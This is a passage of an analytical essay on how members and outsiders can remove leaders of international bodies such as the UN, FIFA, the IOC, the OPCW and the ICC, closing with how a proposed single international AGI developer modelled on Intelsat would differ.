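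The UN Charter has no provision for a vacancy in the office of Secretary-General. The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026) describes contingency plans that include a temporary extension for Guterres or an acting chief. Daniel Safran-Hon, a former UN official, told Reuters that without a Secretary-General nobody could make senior appointments or handle the budget. In 2009, the Joint Inspection Unit recommended that agencies choose a new head at least three months before the old one leaves. An extension would keep Guterres in office because of a failure to agree on his successor, which a term limit should prevent.

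Guterres said in December that his successor must be independent of powerful nations. The selection process discourages such independence, because any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate who has offended it. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, partly defends the process, saying that its messiness may be necessary to get a leader the big powers will listen to. Critics say Guterres lost that influence by falling out with both Washington and Moscow.

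The UN Secretary-General depends on the five permanent members of the Security Council, whereas a FIFA president can make the members depend on him. The Secretary-General's dependence is strongest in the first term, when he or she still needs the five's support for re-election. Some governments told the Joint Inspection Unit that executive heads should serve only one term. A single term of, say, seven years would remove the Secretary-General's worry about re-election, though the five would still decide who got the job.

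## Removing a leader before the term ends

A single long term frees a leader from courting votes, but it can leave members stuck for years with someone who does the job badly or dishonestly. Members who don't want to wait need a way to dismiss the leader early.

Members can remove a leader before the term ends either for cause or for loss of confidence. Removal for cause requires proof that the leader has committed misconduct or can no longer do the job. A leader accused of misconduct can reasonably demand evidence, a hearing and an appeal, so the process is slow and somebody has to judge the facts. Removal for loss of confidence requires only that enough members want somebody else, so the leader can demand little more than a fair count of the votes.

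### The rules at FIFA and the IOC

FIFA's Congress can dismiss a president without giving a reason. The 2024 FIFA Statutes include "election or dismissal of the President" among the Congress's agenda items and specify no grounds for dismissal. These Statutes still seem to be in force, since FIFA mentioned no later revision when it updated its page on them in August 2026.

Any member association can propose an item for FIFA's annual Congress. If a fifth of the associations (43) request an extraordinary Congress in writing and specify the agenda, the Council must hold it within three months, and nobody can alter the agenda. The law professors Marco Becht and Luca Enriques write in ECGI's *The red card football can show Infantino* that a Swiss court could order the meeting if the Council stalled. They also point out that FIFA's rules set elaborate majorities for electing a president but include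 no special rule for removing one. Removal therefore requires the default majority of more than half of the valid votes cast, ignoring abstentions.

FIFA's president would chair the debate on his own dismissal. He has no vote, but he decides who may speak and can exclude delegates who disturb the meeting. The Congress can overrule him. Delegates would have to vote openly. FIFA elects its president by secret ballot, but under the standing orders "voting by secret ballot is prohibited" for all other decisions, and any 15 associations can ask for a roll call.

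FIFA's Ethics Committee handles removal for cause and can ban a president, as it banned Blatter. The members take no part in that decision. A ban also keeps the president out of the next election, whereas the Statutes do not prevent a president dismissed by the Congress from standing again.

The *Olympic Charter* has no procedure for dismissing an IOC president who has lost the members' confidence. The Session can expel a member who has broken the members' oath, harmed the IOC's interests or acted in a way "unworthy of the IOC", and this would end a presidency because only a member can be president. Expulsion requires two-thirds of the votes cast and a proposal from the Executive Board, which the president chairs. Swiss law also gives the members of any association the right to dismiss its officers for good cause. IOC members could try to use that right against a president, but none has yet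 done so.

| Procedure | Who can start it | What it takes | Who presides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIFA: dismissal by the Congress | One association (annual Congress); 43 associations or the Council (extraordinary Congress) | More than half of valid votes | The president |
| FIFA: ban for misconduct | The Ethics Committee's investigators | A ruling by its adjudicators | The chair of the adjudicators |
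| IOC: expulsion by the Session | The Executive Board | Two-thirds of votes cast | The president |

No FIFA Congress has ever dismissed a president. El Plural's *¿Cómo se echa a un presidente de la FIFA?* (2026) describes everything after the 43 signatures as unknown territory.

### The campaign against Infantino

Infantino's opponents came closest to using these rules in August 2026, after he withdrew the FIFA Forward Enterprise plan. On 5 August he met FIFA's senior staff in Rabat. Reuters reported that the secretary general, Mattias Grafström, had just sent employees a memo about a "sad and reproachable series of events". After the meeting, FIFA (2026) announced that Grafström and the management board members who attended had reaffirmed their "full support" for Infantino.

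Michigan Public's *Gianni Infantino gets internal support at crisis meeting* calls Grafström's support notable after that memo. But the support is weak evidence of Infantino's strength, because the staff have no vote at the Congress and the Council that Infantino chairs can dismiss the secretary general. Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, which had just co-hosted the World Cup, said the same day that he had no confidence in Infantino, but Carney had no vote either.

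In its statement of 8 August, FIFA said it would not tolerate any process concerning the president's election that was inconsistent with the Statutes. It also complained about insinuation, which was a reasonable response to anonymous leaks about Infantino's private life. But the statement gave no grounds for refusing a request for an extraordinary Congress, because the Statutes provide for one.

Two days later, the presidents and general secretaries of the European, Asian and North American confederations published an open letter that rejected Infantino's apology without naming him. They argued that the apology treated a failure of judgment as a failure of communication (Fouda, 2026, *UEFA, AFC, CONCACAF target embattled Infantino in damning open letter*).

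Those three confederations have 136 of FIFA's 211 associations. If every association had voted, 106 votes would have been enough to dismiss Infantino, so the rebels could have lost 30 of their own members and still won. But a confederation can't cast its members' votes, and five Asian associations had already declared their loyalty to him.

As far as the public record shows, nobody filed a request for a Congress to dismiss him. UEFA's 55 members could have done so alone, since the rules require only 43. FIFA called an extraordinary Congress for 2026 to choose the hosts of the 2031 and 2035 Women's World Cups. Its published agenda has no item on dismissal, and the rebels could not have added one.

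UEFA chose other methods. Later in August, its leaders and the heads of national associations met in Monaco and unanimously gave UEFA's president a mandate to use "every available institutional, political and legal avenue". They wanted an independent review of the abandoned plan and new leadership for FIFA, according to UEFA (2026). If Infantino stood again, UEFA would work with its partner confederations to offer members a credible alternative. It also provisionally suspended its boycott of FIFA competitions, which had been its strongest means of pressure.

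Timing may explain why the rebels preferred to wait for the election. FIFA must give two months' notice of an extraordinary Congress, so a request filed on the day of the open letter would have led to a vote between mid-October and 10 November. Winning it would have removed Infantino at most four or five months before the election. But the rebels would have had to win an open vote instead of a secret one, and a defeat would have given him a fresh endorsement before the election. Waiting did require a rival candidate, which they didn't have until November, whereas a dismissal motion can go ahead without one because a vice-president can take over until the next Congress.

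Infantino used the time to win members back. Dunbar reports that he visited Caribbean associations in August, even though Victor Montagliani, the head of their confederation, had asked him not to. In September he proposed consulting the associations about reforming how FIFA makes decisions (Choi, 2026, *Infantino proposes consulting federations to reform FIFA*). In October he apologised to the Council and offered larger grants.

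Sheikh Salman, the Asian confederation's president and a signatory of the August letter, endorsed Infantino at a congress in Tokyo on 23 October and embraced him in front of the delegates. Federalna's *Azijska fudbalska konfederacija podržala Infantina za novi mandat na čelu FIFA-e* (2026) reports that Salman acknowledged past problems but asked people not to connect them with the endorsement. He expected most, but not all, Asian associations to follow him.

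Without Asia, the European and North American confederations have at most 90 votes, 16 short of a majority. In *This is no time for despair* (2026), written six days after the Tokyo congress, Miguel Maduro and Nick McGeehan of FairSquare reviewed the withdrawals of support, legal steps and damaging leaks, and concluded that "none of it seems to be working". They urged opponents to rely on the term limit instead.

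### Why a revolt can fail when most members would gain from it

A federation deciding whether to join a revolt has to consider what happens if it fails. Let p be the probability that the revolt succeeds. If it does, the federation gains b, for example from better management and the new president's gratitude. If it fails, the federation loses c, perhaps through delayed grants or lost committee seats. Joining makes sense only if

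p × b > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (b + c).

Suppose the 211 federations fall into three groups, with the following invented figures.

| Federations | Number | Gain b | Loss c | Join if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 60 | $4 million | $1 million | 20% |
| Middling | 50 | $3 million | $3 million | 50% |
| Dependent on FIFA | 101 | $2 million | $8 million | 80% |

All 211 federations would be better off without the president. But if they all think a revolt has a 30 per cent chance of success, only the 60 rich ones join. Sixty is enough to call a Congress but 46 short of a majority, so the revolt fails, as the federations thought it probably would.

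If something convinced everybody that the rebels had a 55 per cent chance of success, the middling federations would join too, and the rebels would win with 110 votes. Confederation presidents have no votes to deliver, but they matter because a prominent defection like Salman's lowers everyone's estimate of the chance of success.

The other way is to reduce c. If a fixed formula protected the grants, a failed revolt might cost each middling federation only $1 million in lost favours. Each one's threshold would then fall from 50 to 25 per cent, and the revolt would succeed even if no federation became more optimistic. A secret ballot would reduce c further, because the president could punish only whole regions or nobody. With c close to zero, even the dependent federations could safely vote to remove him.

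The rebels' financial promises in 2026 raised b but did not reduce c. In their September letter, Čeferin and Montagliani assured associations that the $20 million already promised to each of them would continue in full. This addressed the fear that money would dry up if Infantino left, but it did not protect an association that joined the revolt if he stayed in office. UEFA demanded transparent, objective rules to protect development money. Those rules would have reduced c, but FIFA would have had to adopt them while Infantino was still president.

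FIFA's disciplinary powers may add to the risk. The Council can temporarily suspend an association for serious violations and, in exceptional circumstances, replace its leaders with a "normalisation committee". The Council needs proper grounds, and there is no sign that it threatened any of the rebels with either measure in 2026. But a federation president who depends on FIFA's goodwill could lose his own job as well as his association's grants.

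Becht and Enriques think an open vote could help the rebels, because some associations might be too embarrassed to defend the president in public. This is plausible for Norway or England, where supporters and the press opposed Infantino. For an association that gets most of its income from FIFA, the president's reaction probably matters more than the public's.

The model makes rebellion look easier than it is, because a federation that stays out of a successful revolt also gets a better-run FIFA. Only the part of b that depends on taking part should count, so the real thresholds are probably higher than those in the table. The model also assumes that every federation wants the president gone. By September the African and South American confederations had both backed Infantino, and many of their members may have thought they would lose from his removal. If so, b is negative for them, and neither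 secrecy nor protected grants would make them rebel.

### Three heads who had to leave

Members of other international bodies have forced out leaders mid-term. In the three cases below, an investigation gave members a reason that was hard to dismiss as a policy dispute.

Mauricio Claver-Carone, an American, became president of the Inter-American Development Bank in October 2020. In 2022 an anonymous complaint accused him of a relationship with a subordinate. The bank's directors hired an outside law firm, which found evidence of the relationship and reported that he had raised her pay by more than 45 per cent in about a year. He denied the relationship and criticised the inquiry. The directors unanimously recommended his removal on 22 September, and the governors, who represent the member countries, removed him four days later.

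The bank weights each country's votes by its shares, and the United States has about 30 per cent. The Biden administration wanted Claver-Carone removed, a choice that politics may have made easier because Donald Trump had nominated him. With the largest shareholder against him, other countries had little reason to fear that the vote would fail. In the model's terms, p was close to 1, so even a high c would hardly have mattered.

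Kamil Idris of Sudan, the director-general of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), left office without a vote on his removal. An internal audit found that he had joined the agency in 1982 with a birth date nine years too early, which made him look more experienced than he was. He blamed an error and denied wrongdoing. When WIPO's members met in September 2007, African states resisted attempts to act against him, and the members failed to approve the next budget. In November he agreed to an early election for his successor, and he left in 2008, about a year before his term was due to end.

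WIPO earns most of its income from patent and trademark fees, so rich countries could not put much pressure on Idris by withholding their dues. Refusing to approve the budget still worked, because he could not run the agency normally without one. A negotiated departure also spared his allies from voting against him.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) removed its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in July 2026. The court's member states elect and dismiss the prosecutor, who is not its executive head. Khan, a British barrister, was elected in 2021 for nine years. An aide accused him of sexual misconduct, which he denies. He stepped aside in May 2025. In June 2026 the executive committee of the Assembly of States Parties, where the member states meet, found that he had committed serious misconduct and suspended him.

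On 24 July the Assembly removed Karim Khan by the votes of 82 of its 125 members, according to Xinhua's *ICC Prosecutor Karim Khan removed from office over alleged sexual misconduct* (2026). He was the first chief prosecutor to lose his post in this way. The court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, requires a secret ballot and a majority of all member states, which meant 63 votes. NPR's *ICC member states vote to remove chief prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026) reports that Sierra Leone's proposal to make removal harder failed. Removing a judge requires two-thirds of all members, which would have been 84 votes, two more than were cast against Khan.

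Khan's supporters considered the case political because he had sought arrest warrants for Israeli leaders and the United States had sanctioned him. But the United States is not a member of the court and had no vote. The Palestinian ambassador to the Netherlands denied that the decision was a proxy vote on any of the court's investigations, according to ABC News' *The ICC looks ahead after the ouster of its chief prosecutor* (2026). Khan said through his lawyer that he would challenge his removal. He cannot appeal, but he can complain to the labour tribunal in Geneva that hears ICC staff disputes. His two deputies are running the office until the members elect a successor.

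### José Bustani and the danger of easy removal

The dismissal of José Bustani in 2002 is the best argument against making removal as easy as possible. The preceding cases might suggest doing so, because an organisation can usually replace a good head it dismissed by mistake, whereas a bad one may stay for decades.

Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects countries' chemical stockpiles and factories. In 2000 the members unanimously reappointed him for a term ending in 2005. In early 2002 the United States demanded that he leave, accusing him of mismanagement and confrontational behaviour. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to persuade Iraq to join the chemical weapons treaty, which would have brought in OPCW inspectors while Washington was considering war.

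The American motion failed in the OPCW's Executive Council, winning only 17 votes from the 41 members. The United States then obtained a special session of all the member states, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. The treaty contained no procedure for dismissing a director-general, and no independent inquiry had examined the accusations.

Excluding abstentions, Bustani's opponents cast 87 per cent of the votes, but they made up less than half of the 98 states that took part and a third of the organisation's 145 members. He would have kept his job under the ICC's rule, which requires a majority of all members, but lost it under FIFA's, which ignores abstentions.

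Fear probably influenced this vote, as it does at FIFA, but here the states had reason to fear the party seeking the removal. The United States paid 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget, and members worried that it would stop paying if Bustani stayed. A government that thought his dismissal wrong could vote against it and annoy Washington, or abstain and let it happen. Smaller countries also had to consider their own relations with the United States.

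Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which ruled in his favour in July 2003 (Judgment No. 2232). It held that the independence of international civil servants is essential to the proper functioning of international organisations, and that members could not end a fixed term simply because they wanted to. The tribunal set aside the dismissal and awarded him his pay for the rest of the term, plus €50,000 for moral injury. But he did not return to the post, which Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had held for a year by then, so the United States kept the change of leadership it had wanted.

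The OPCW survived his removal and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2013, which supports the argument that a wrongful dismissal need not ruin an organisation. The effect on later heads is harder to see. A director-general who knows that a powerful member can have him dismissed may avoid offending it, and nobody outside his office will hear about the inspections he decided not to propose. This is a serious problem for any body that has to check on powerful members.

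Requiring proof of misconduct would have protected Bustani and still allowed the members to remove Khan and Claver-Carone. It would also protect entrenched leaders who haven't broken any rule that investigators can identify. M'Bow ran UNESCO badly for years without anyone proving a personal offence. Infantino's critics accused him of deception and abuse of power, but FIFA insisted that the Forward Enterprise plan had fully complied with its regulations. The requirement would also make members depend on investigators who may owe their posts to the leadership.

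A vote of no confidence can be safer than the one that removed Bustani if it requires a majority of all members and a secret ballot. Abstentions would then count in the head's favour, so a powerful state would have to persuade most members to vote for removal, and it couldn't check how they had voted. It could still threaten to withdraw its money from the whole organisation if the head stayed. To prevent that, the organisation would need income that no single member can cut off.

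## Prosecutors, courts, sponsors and breakaway bodies

Outsiders can force out a leader whom the members would keep. On 2 June 2015 Sepp Blatter announced that he would leave FIFA's presidency, four days after the members had elected him to a fifth term. The pressure on him came mainly from American and Swiss prosecutors.

### The fall of Sepp Blatter

Early on 27 May 2015, Swiss police acting at the request of the United States arrested seven football officials at the Baur au Lac, a Zurich hotel where they were staying for the FIFA Congress. Prosecutors in Brooklyn published charges the same day against nine football officials and five businessmen. They alleged more than $150 million in bribes and kickbacks over 24 years, mostly for television and marketing rights in the Americas. Blatter was not among the accused. Swiss prosecutors seized files at FIFA's headquarters for their own inquiry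 into how Russia and Qatar had won the right to host World Cups.

On Thursday Michel Platini asked Blatter to resign, but he refused. On Friday, two days after the arrests, the Congress gave Blatter 133 votes and Prince Ali bin Hussein 73. Blatter was just short of the two-thirds he needed on the first ballot, but Prince Ali conceded before a second. Most associations were still willing to keep their president, and without outside interference he could have stayed until 2019.

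The following Monday the *New York Times* reported that Jérôme Valcke, Blatter's secretary general, had transferred $10 million in 2008 to accounts controlled by Jack Warner, one of the accused. FIFA denied that Valcke was involved. On Tuesday a letter to Valcke about the payment came to light. That evening Blatter, whom the United States never charged, said he would step down once an extraordinary Congress had chosen a successor, because he had the support of FIFA's members but not of the whole football world.

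Sponsors acted more slowly than prosecutors. Visa threatened in May to reconsider its contract, but most sponsors only expressed concern. On 25 September Swiss prosecutors opened criminal proceedings against Blatter himself. A week later Coca-Cola, McDonald's, Visa and the brewer AB InBev called on him to leave at once. He refused, and FIFA's ethics committee suspended him six days later. Prosecutors had already done most of the damage to his position, so the sponsors' statements probably hastened his exit by months at most.

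Sponsors' money may have mattered more to the officials who stayed. FIFA lost $122 million in 2015, its first annual loss since 2002, partly because it had trouble signing new sponsors. In December American prosecutors charged 16 more officials, bringing the total alleged bribes to more than $200 million. Raskin (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, repeated that figure in a letter to Gianni Infantino. FIFA's members approved the reforms of February 2016 under this pressure.

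### How American law reached a Swiss association

American prosecutors charged individuals and marketing companies but not FIFA. They treated FIFA and the confederations as victims of their own officials. The United States later agreed to return about $201 million in seized money to these organisations.

The evidence came partly from a tax case. Chuck Blazer, the American general secretary of the North American confederation CONCACAF, had not filed tax returns for years. When federal agents confronted him in 2011, he agreed to cooperate and secretly recorded other officials. He pleaded guilty in 2013.

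Wire fraud, one of the main charges, requires a scheme to defraud and a message or payment that crosses an American state or national border. Under the law on honest services fraud, an official who takes a bribe defrauds his organisation of the loyalty he owes it. A South American official who took a bribe to sell his confederation's television rights to an Argentine company could therefore commit an American crime if the money passed through a bank in New York. Prosecutors also used racketeering law, which let them treat many separate deals as one conspiracy and include bribes too old to charge on their own.

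They still needed Switzerland to hand over the suspects. Swiss authorities extradite only for conduct that is a crime in both countries. Swiss law at that time punished bribery in private business as a form of unfair competition, which met this requirement.

American judges disagreed about whether honest services fraud covered bribery between foreigners in private organisations. In March 2023 a jury convicted Hernan Lopez, a former Fox executive, and Full Play, an Argentine marketing company. Judge Pamela Chen overturned the verdicts that September, after the Supreme Court had narrowed the doctrine in other cases. An appeals court restored them in July 2025. According to Raskin, the appeals court found that the bribed officials had violated a duty to their own associations.

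Five months after that victory, the Justice Department asked to drop the case. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Wants DOJ to Justify Dismissal of FIFA Bribery Indictments* (2026) reports that the solicitor general, who represents the government at the Supreme Court, had effectively ordered the Brooklyn prosecutors to abandon it. Chen dismissed the charges on 27 May 2026, exactly 11 years after the arrests. According to KEYT's *Judge dismisses bribery case involving FIFA* (2026), the US attorney, Joseph Nocella, told her the prosecution "doesn't fit with the administration's priorities". Bloomberg Government's *World Cup Bribery Convictions at Risk as US Wins Dismissals* reports that Chen said she had little authority to refuse the request.

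FIFA (2026) told the court that it took no position on why dismissal was appropriate. The department said it was not trying to undo other convictions or guilty pleas, KRDO reports, but Raskin writes that four more defendants have asked for the same treatment. In August prosecutors also planned deferred prosecution agreements with Full Play's owners, according to Law360's *DPAs At Hand For Argentine Media Co. Bosses In FIFA Case*. Under such an agreement, prosecutors normally drop the charges if the defendant meets certain conditions.

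### The acquittals of Blatter and Platini

The Swiss case against Blatter and Platini concerned the same two-million-franc payment that had led to their bans. Platini's written contract from 1999 gave him 300,000 francs a year for advising Blatter. Both men said they had agreed orally on a million a year, and that FIFA could not afford the rest at the time. Prosecutors thought the two men had invented the oral agreement and charged them with fraud, among other offences.

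The Federal Criminal Court acquitted both men in July 2022 because it had serious doubts about the prosecutors' account of events. Its appeals chamber acquitted them again in March 2025. The prosecutors did not take the case further, so the acquittals are final.

The acquittals mean that the state could not prove a crime. The ethics committee may still have been right to ban the two men, because an official can break conflict-of-interest rules without committing fraud. The acquittals have no bearing on the American charges, which concerned other people and payments.

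The acquittals show how much a criminal case can change before a court reaches a verdict. Platini was the favourite for the FIFA presidency when the case began, and Infantino had held the job for six years by the first acquittal. The Daily Beast's *Trump's FIFA suck-up Gianni Infantino humiliated on eve of World Cup* reports that Platini has filed a complaint accusing Infantino of leading a conspiracy to keep him out. Nobody has proved this, but Michael Lauber, the Swiss attorney general, met Infantino several times in 2016 and 2017 without keeping minutes, while his office was investigating FIFA matters. A court removed Lauber from the football cases in 2019, and he resigned the next year. Special prosecutors investigated the meetings and closed their case against Infantino in 2023 without charges.

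Another Swiss prosecution ended without a verdict in 2020 because the time limit had expired. Three former German football officials and a former FIFA secretary general had been on trial over a payment connected with the 2006 World Cup.

### Swiss reforms and the problem of immunity

Swiss prosecutors had earlier been able to do little about bribery in sport. They knew that ISL had paid kickbacks to João Havelange and Ricardo Teixeira, but commercial bribery was not a crime in Switzerland when the payments were made. They closed the case in 2010 after Havelange, Teixeira and FIFA had paid a total of 5.5 million francs.

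Switzerland made private bribery an offence in 2006, but only where it distorted competition and somebody filed a complaint. This left it unclear whether the law covered bribes for votes on where to hold a tournament. In September 2015 the Swiss parliament moved the offence into the criminal code. Since July 2016 the offence has applied whether or not the bribery distorts competition, and prosecutors can act without a complaint except in minor cases.

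A second law, which the press called "Lex FIFA", took effect in January 2016, although parliament had passed it before the arrests. It classes the leaders of international sports federations based in Switzerland as politically exposed persons, a category that also includes senior politicians. Banks must look more closely at where such clients' money comes from.

Both laws target secret payments to individuals. A grant that FIFA pays openly to an association, under rules approved by its own bodies, would hardly count as a bribe under either. The law on money laundering generally applies only to the proceeds of crimes with a maximum sentence of more than three years, so it generally doesn't cover private bribery, which carries a maximum of three.

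Prosecutors would have found it much harder to act against a UN agency. The police could not have seized files at the World Health Organization's headquarters in Geneva, because its premises and archives are inviolable. Prosecutors would have had to ask the agency to waive its officials' immunity, and in practice such requests go to the executive head or his staff.

Requests to waive immunity sometimes succeed. In 2005 Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, waived the immunity of Alexander Yakovlev, a procurement officer who had taken money from UN contractors, and Yakovlev pleaded guilty in New York the same day. But a request would be less likely to succeed if it concerned an official whom the head of the organization wanted to protect, or the head himself.

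Immunity for official acts also leaves private conduct open to prosecution, so the head of a treaty organisation can be easier to remove over an alleged assault than over how he runs the organisation. In May 2011, New York police arrested Dominique Strauss-Kahn, the managing director of the International Monetary Fund, on suspicion of sexual assault in a hotel room. He resigned within days. Prosecutors dropped the charges that August, after Christine Lagarde had replaced him.

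### How boxing got a new federation

A federation's members can also leave and set up a new one. Members of amateur boxing's federation did this with help from the IOC, which could give the new body the Olympic recognition the old one had lost.

The IOC suspended recognition of the International Boxing Association (IBA) in 2019 over its finances, governance and refereeing, and organised the boxing tournaments at the next two Summer Games itself. Umar Kremlev, who became IBA president in 2020, paid off its debts with money from Gazprom, the Russian state gas company. This made the IBA less dependent on Olympic income.

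World Boxing, a rival federation, launched in April 2023. Joining it was risky at first because a national federation could lose its place in IBA competitions, and World Boxing could not yet promise its members anything at the Olympics. In June 2023 the IOC Session withdrew recognition from the IBA by 69 votes to one, with ten abstentions, and CAS rejected the IBA's appeal in April 2024. The IOC also said that boxing would drop out of the 2028 Games in Los Angeles unless the sport found a new partner by early 2025. Every national federation that wanted to send boxers to Los Angeles now had a reason to join a rival and to want others to join too.

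World Boxing had nearly 80 members when the IOC provisionally recognised it in February 2025. The IOC Session restored boxing to the 2028 programme a month later. Boris van der Vorst, whom the IBA had wrongly kept out of its 2022 election, was World Boxing's first elected president. Gennady Golovkin, a former world champion from Kazakhstan, succeeded him unopposed in November 2025.

Kremlev stayed at the head of the IBA, but the IOC made his office less valuable by taking away the Olympics. For boxers this was nearly as good as a change of president, though it took six years and two Olympic tournaments without a recognised federation. Golovkin's unopposed election suggests that a new federation can soon start to resemble older ones.

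### UEFA's boycott

UEFA made a similar threat against FIFA in 2026 and got a result within two days. On 30 July its members voted 55–0 to stay out of FIFA competitions, according to Al-Monitor's *UEFA boycott World Cup and FIFA tournaments over stake sale plans* (2026). They would return only if Infantino abandoned FIFA Forward Enterprise entirely and FIFA gave what UEFA called "binding assurances" that it would never again open its competitions or governance to private owners.

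At 3 a.m. the next day, FIFA was still defending the plan and blaming press reports for disrupting its consultation. FIFA published a statement from Infantino dropping the plan, timestamped 11:30 p.m. the same day.

FIFA had far more to lose than to gain. If the boycott had cut its expected revenue by 30 per cent, it would have lost as much in one four-year period as the sale could raise. Investors would also probably not have paid full price for a World Cup without France, Spain or England. Europe's associations together stood to lose about $550 million in Forward grants, but many could manage without this money, and UEFA earns billions of euros a year from its own competitions.

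UEFA initially maintained the boycott. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Europe maintains World Cup boycott threat after Gianni Infantino’s FIFA crisis meeting* reports that on 6 August UEFA still wanted assurances and repeated that it had lost confidence in Infantino. Its teams were due to miss the under-20 Women's World Cup, which opened on 5 September in Poland, a UEFA member. Later in August, according to UEFA, FIFA confirmed in writing that it had withdrawn the plan "irrevocably and permanently". UEFA then suspended the boycott.

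UEFA tied the boycott to the plan, so Infantino could end the boycott by giving up the investors and still keep his job. A boycott that lasted until he resigned would have been much harder for him to accept, and European players might have missed tournaments for months. UEFA would also have found it harder to justify a boycott to overturn an election than one to stop a sale.

### UEFA's search for evidence

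Harding (2026), in *UEFA to bring criminal complaint against Infantino*, reports that on 27 August UEFA was preparing a complaint under Article 158 of the Swiss criminal code, on criminal mismanagement. Article 158 covers people who look after somebody else's assets, breach their duties and cause a loss.

UEFA alleges that Infantino developed the plan in secret and bypassed FIFA's Council. It also alleges that the plan undervalued FIFA's commercial rights, which had not been put up for open auction or independently valued. Harding reports that UEFA wants to know more about a meeting in a New York hotel on the eve of the World Cup final. Two of the five FIFA directors present reportedly refused to endorse the plan.

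Much of the evidence may be in the United States. Section 1782, a US law, lets federal courts order people or companies in their district to produce documents for use in a foreign proceeding. The foreign case need not have started, but it must be reasonably likely. Carlton Fields' *District Court's Order Details 28 USC § 1782 Requirements* quotes a New York court saying that judges "routinely" grant such requests without first hearing the other side. UEFA filed requests in New York, Florida and Colorado, according to Front Office Sports (2026). It wants records from two FIFA subsidiaries in Florida, the bank J.P. Morgan, and Thrive Capital, Joshua Kushner's investment firm.

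FIFA has resisted in its Florida filing, asking why UEFA "bypassed" the Swiss courts and arguing that the conditions of Article 158 are not met (Front Office Sports, 2026). The second argument may be strong. FIFA never sold the stake, so UEFA might have to show that FIFA lost money just by preparing the sale, for example on advisers' fees.

In November Judge Jeannette Vargas refused to let the two subsidiaries intervene in the New York case. She noted that neither they nor FIFA seemed likely to be a party to the Swiss proceedings, which would be against Infantino. UEFA was still only considering the Swiss complaint. Vargas had not yet decided whether UEFA should get the documents (Gallagher, 2026, *FIFA subsidiaries lose bid to intervene in UEFA disclosure case*), and FIFA stressed that nobody had been ordered to produce any.

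The documents could matter even if the complaint fails. FIFA's members have never had an independent account of how the plan came about, and a court order could give them one without the consent of FIFA's leadership. That may not happen before the vote on 18 March. Because UEFA wants Infantino to leave office, members will also have reason to ask what UEFA has left out of anything it publishes.

### When outside pressure works

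Prosecutors need jurisdiction, evidence and the will to use them. The Americans had all three in 2015, partly by luck, since Blazer might not have cooperated if he had paid his taxes. A jury later accepted their evidence, and in 2025 an appeals court confirmed their jurisdiction, but by then the Justice Department no longer wanted to pursue the case. The Swiss had jurisdiction over FIFA, but for years they lacked a suitable law, and later their attorney general compromised his own investigations.

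Sponsors and other funders have influence only if they can afford to leave and the organisation can't easily replace them. During the Salt Lake City scandal, American sponsors withheld money that the IOC depended on. Gazprom's money protected Kremlev from similar pressure for a time, and FIFA's savings could do the same for Infantino. Reserves of $6 billion, the level his opponents expected, would replace all of FIFA's expected income for about 20 months. If he spends more than half of the reserves on grants, as he proposed in October, he will please the associations but have less protection against a boycott.

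Members who threaten to leave also need somewhere else to compete. National boxing federations had World Boxing, which the IOC was willing to recognise. UEFA had its own tournaments and the best teams. If a small association were the only one to leave FIFA, it would have no one to play. FIFA has no rival now, but in 2026 it took seriously the possibility that Europe could become one.

### Whom outside pressure serves

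One objection to such pressure is that only powerful countries and associations can apply it. In 2015 Vladimir Putin accused the United States of trying to extend its jurisdiction to other countries. Blatter suggested that there would have been no arrests if the United States had been chosen over Qatar to host the 2022 World Cup. Their suspicion was not absurd, but more than 20 defendants pleaded guilty, so the bribery was real whatever prompted the investigation. The first charges also mainly concerned deals in the Americas, where the evidence was strongest, rather than Qatar's winning bid.

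The dismissal of 2026 gives the objection more weight. Raskin links it to the favours FIFA had done for Donald Trump, including the Peace Prize and the lease of an office in Trump Tower. Raskin is a political opponent of Trump, and his letter shows a suspicious sequence of events but doesn't prove a bargain. Bloomberg Government's *US Attorney Dropped FIFA Bribery Case at Trump Official's Behest* reports a more ordinary explanation, that the Justice Department's leaders feared the Supreme Court would take the case and rule against them. Either way, a football official considering a bribe has less to fear from American prosecutors than he had in 2015. A FIFA president who worries about prosecution also has a reason to befriend the government that would prosecute him.

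Boycotts also work better for some regions than others. African associations stayed out of the 1966 World Cup because FIFA had not guaranteed Africa a place, and the tournament went ahead without them. The boycott worked, but FIFA didn't give Africa a guaranteed place until 1970, whereas UEFA got its way in two days. UEFA's interests in 2026 happened to coincide with those of members who wanted a properly governed FIFA, but they might not in a dispute about sending more of Europe's football revenue to poorer associations.

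Leaving everything to FIFA's members would not have been neutral either, since they had just re-elected Blatter. It is safer if several countries can prosecute, because a leader would find it harder to befriend them all. French courts convicted Lamine Diack, the former head of world athletics, in a case that didn't depend on the American or Swiss authorities.

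## How a global AI developer would differ from these bodies

Prosecutors, sponsors and breakaway federations could pressure sports leaders because they did not depend on those leaders for anything vital. A global AI developer would face fewer such outsiders, because it would build the most advanced AI on behalf of many countries and its members would try to stop anyone else from doing so.

### Proposals for a single developer

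The proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Only MAGIC would be allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Others have called for a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory. These proposals range from a shared safety laboratory to a public competitor to the big AI companies, and many would not create a monopoly.

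MacAskill prefers a different precedent. He and Rose Hadshar wrote Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) about Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global satellite network. Members' votes depended on how much they used the system. The United States started with 60.1 per cent, but fourteen kinds of important decision required a further 12.5 per cent, so it needed some European support. It also had to agree to renegotiate later, and the definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped its share at 40 per cent.

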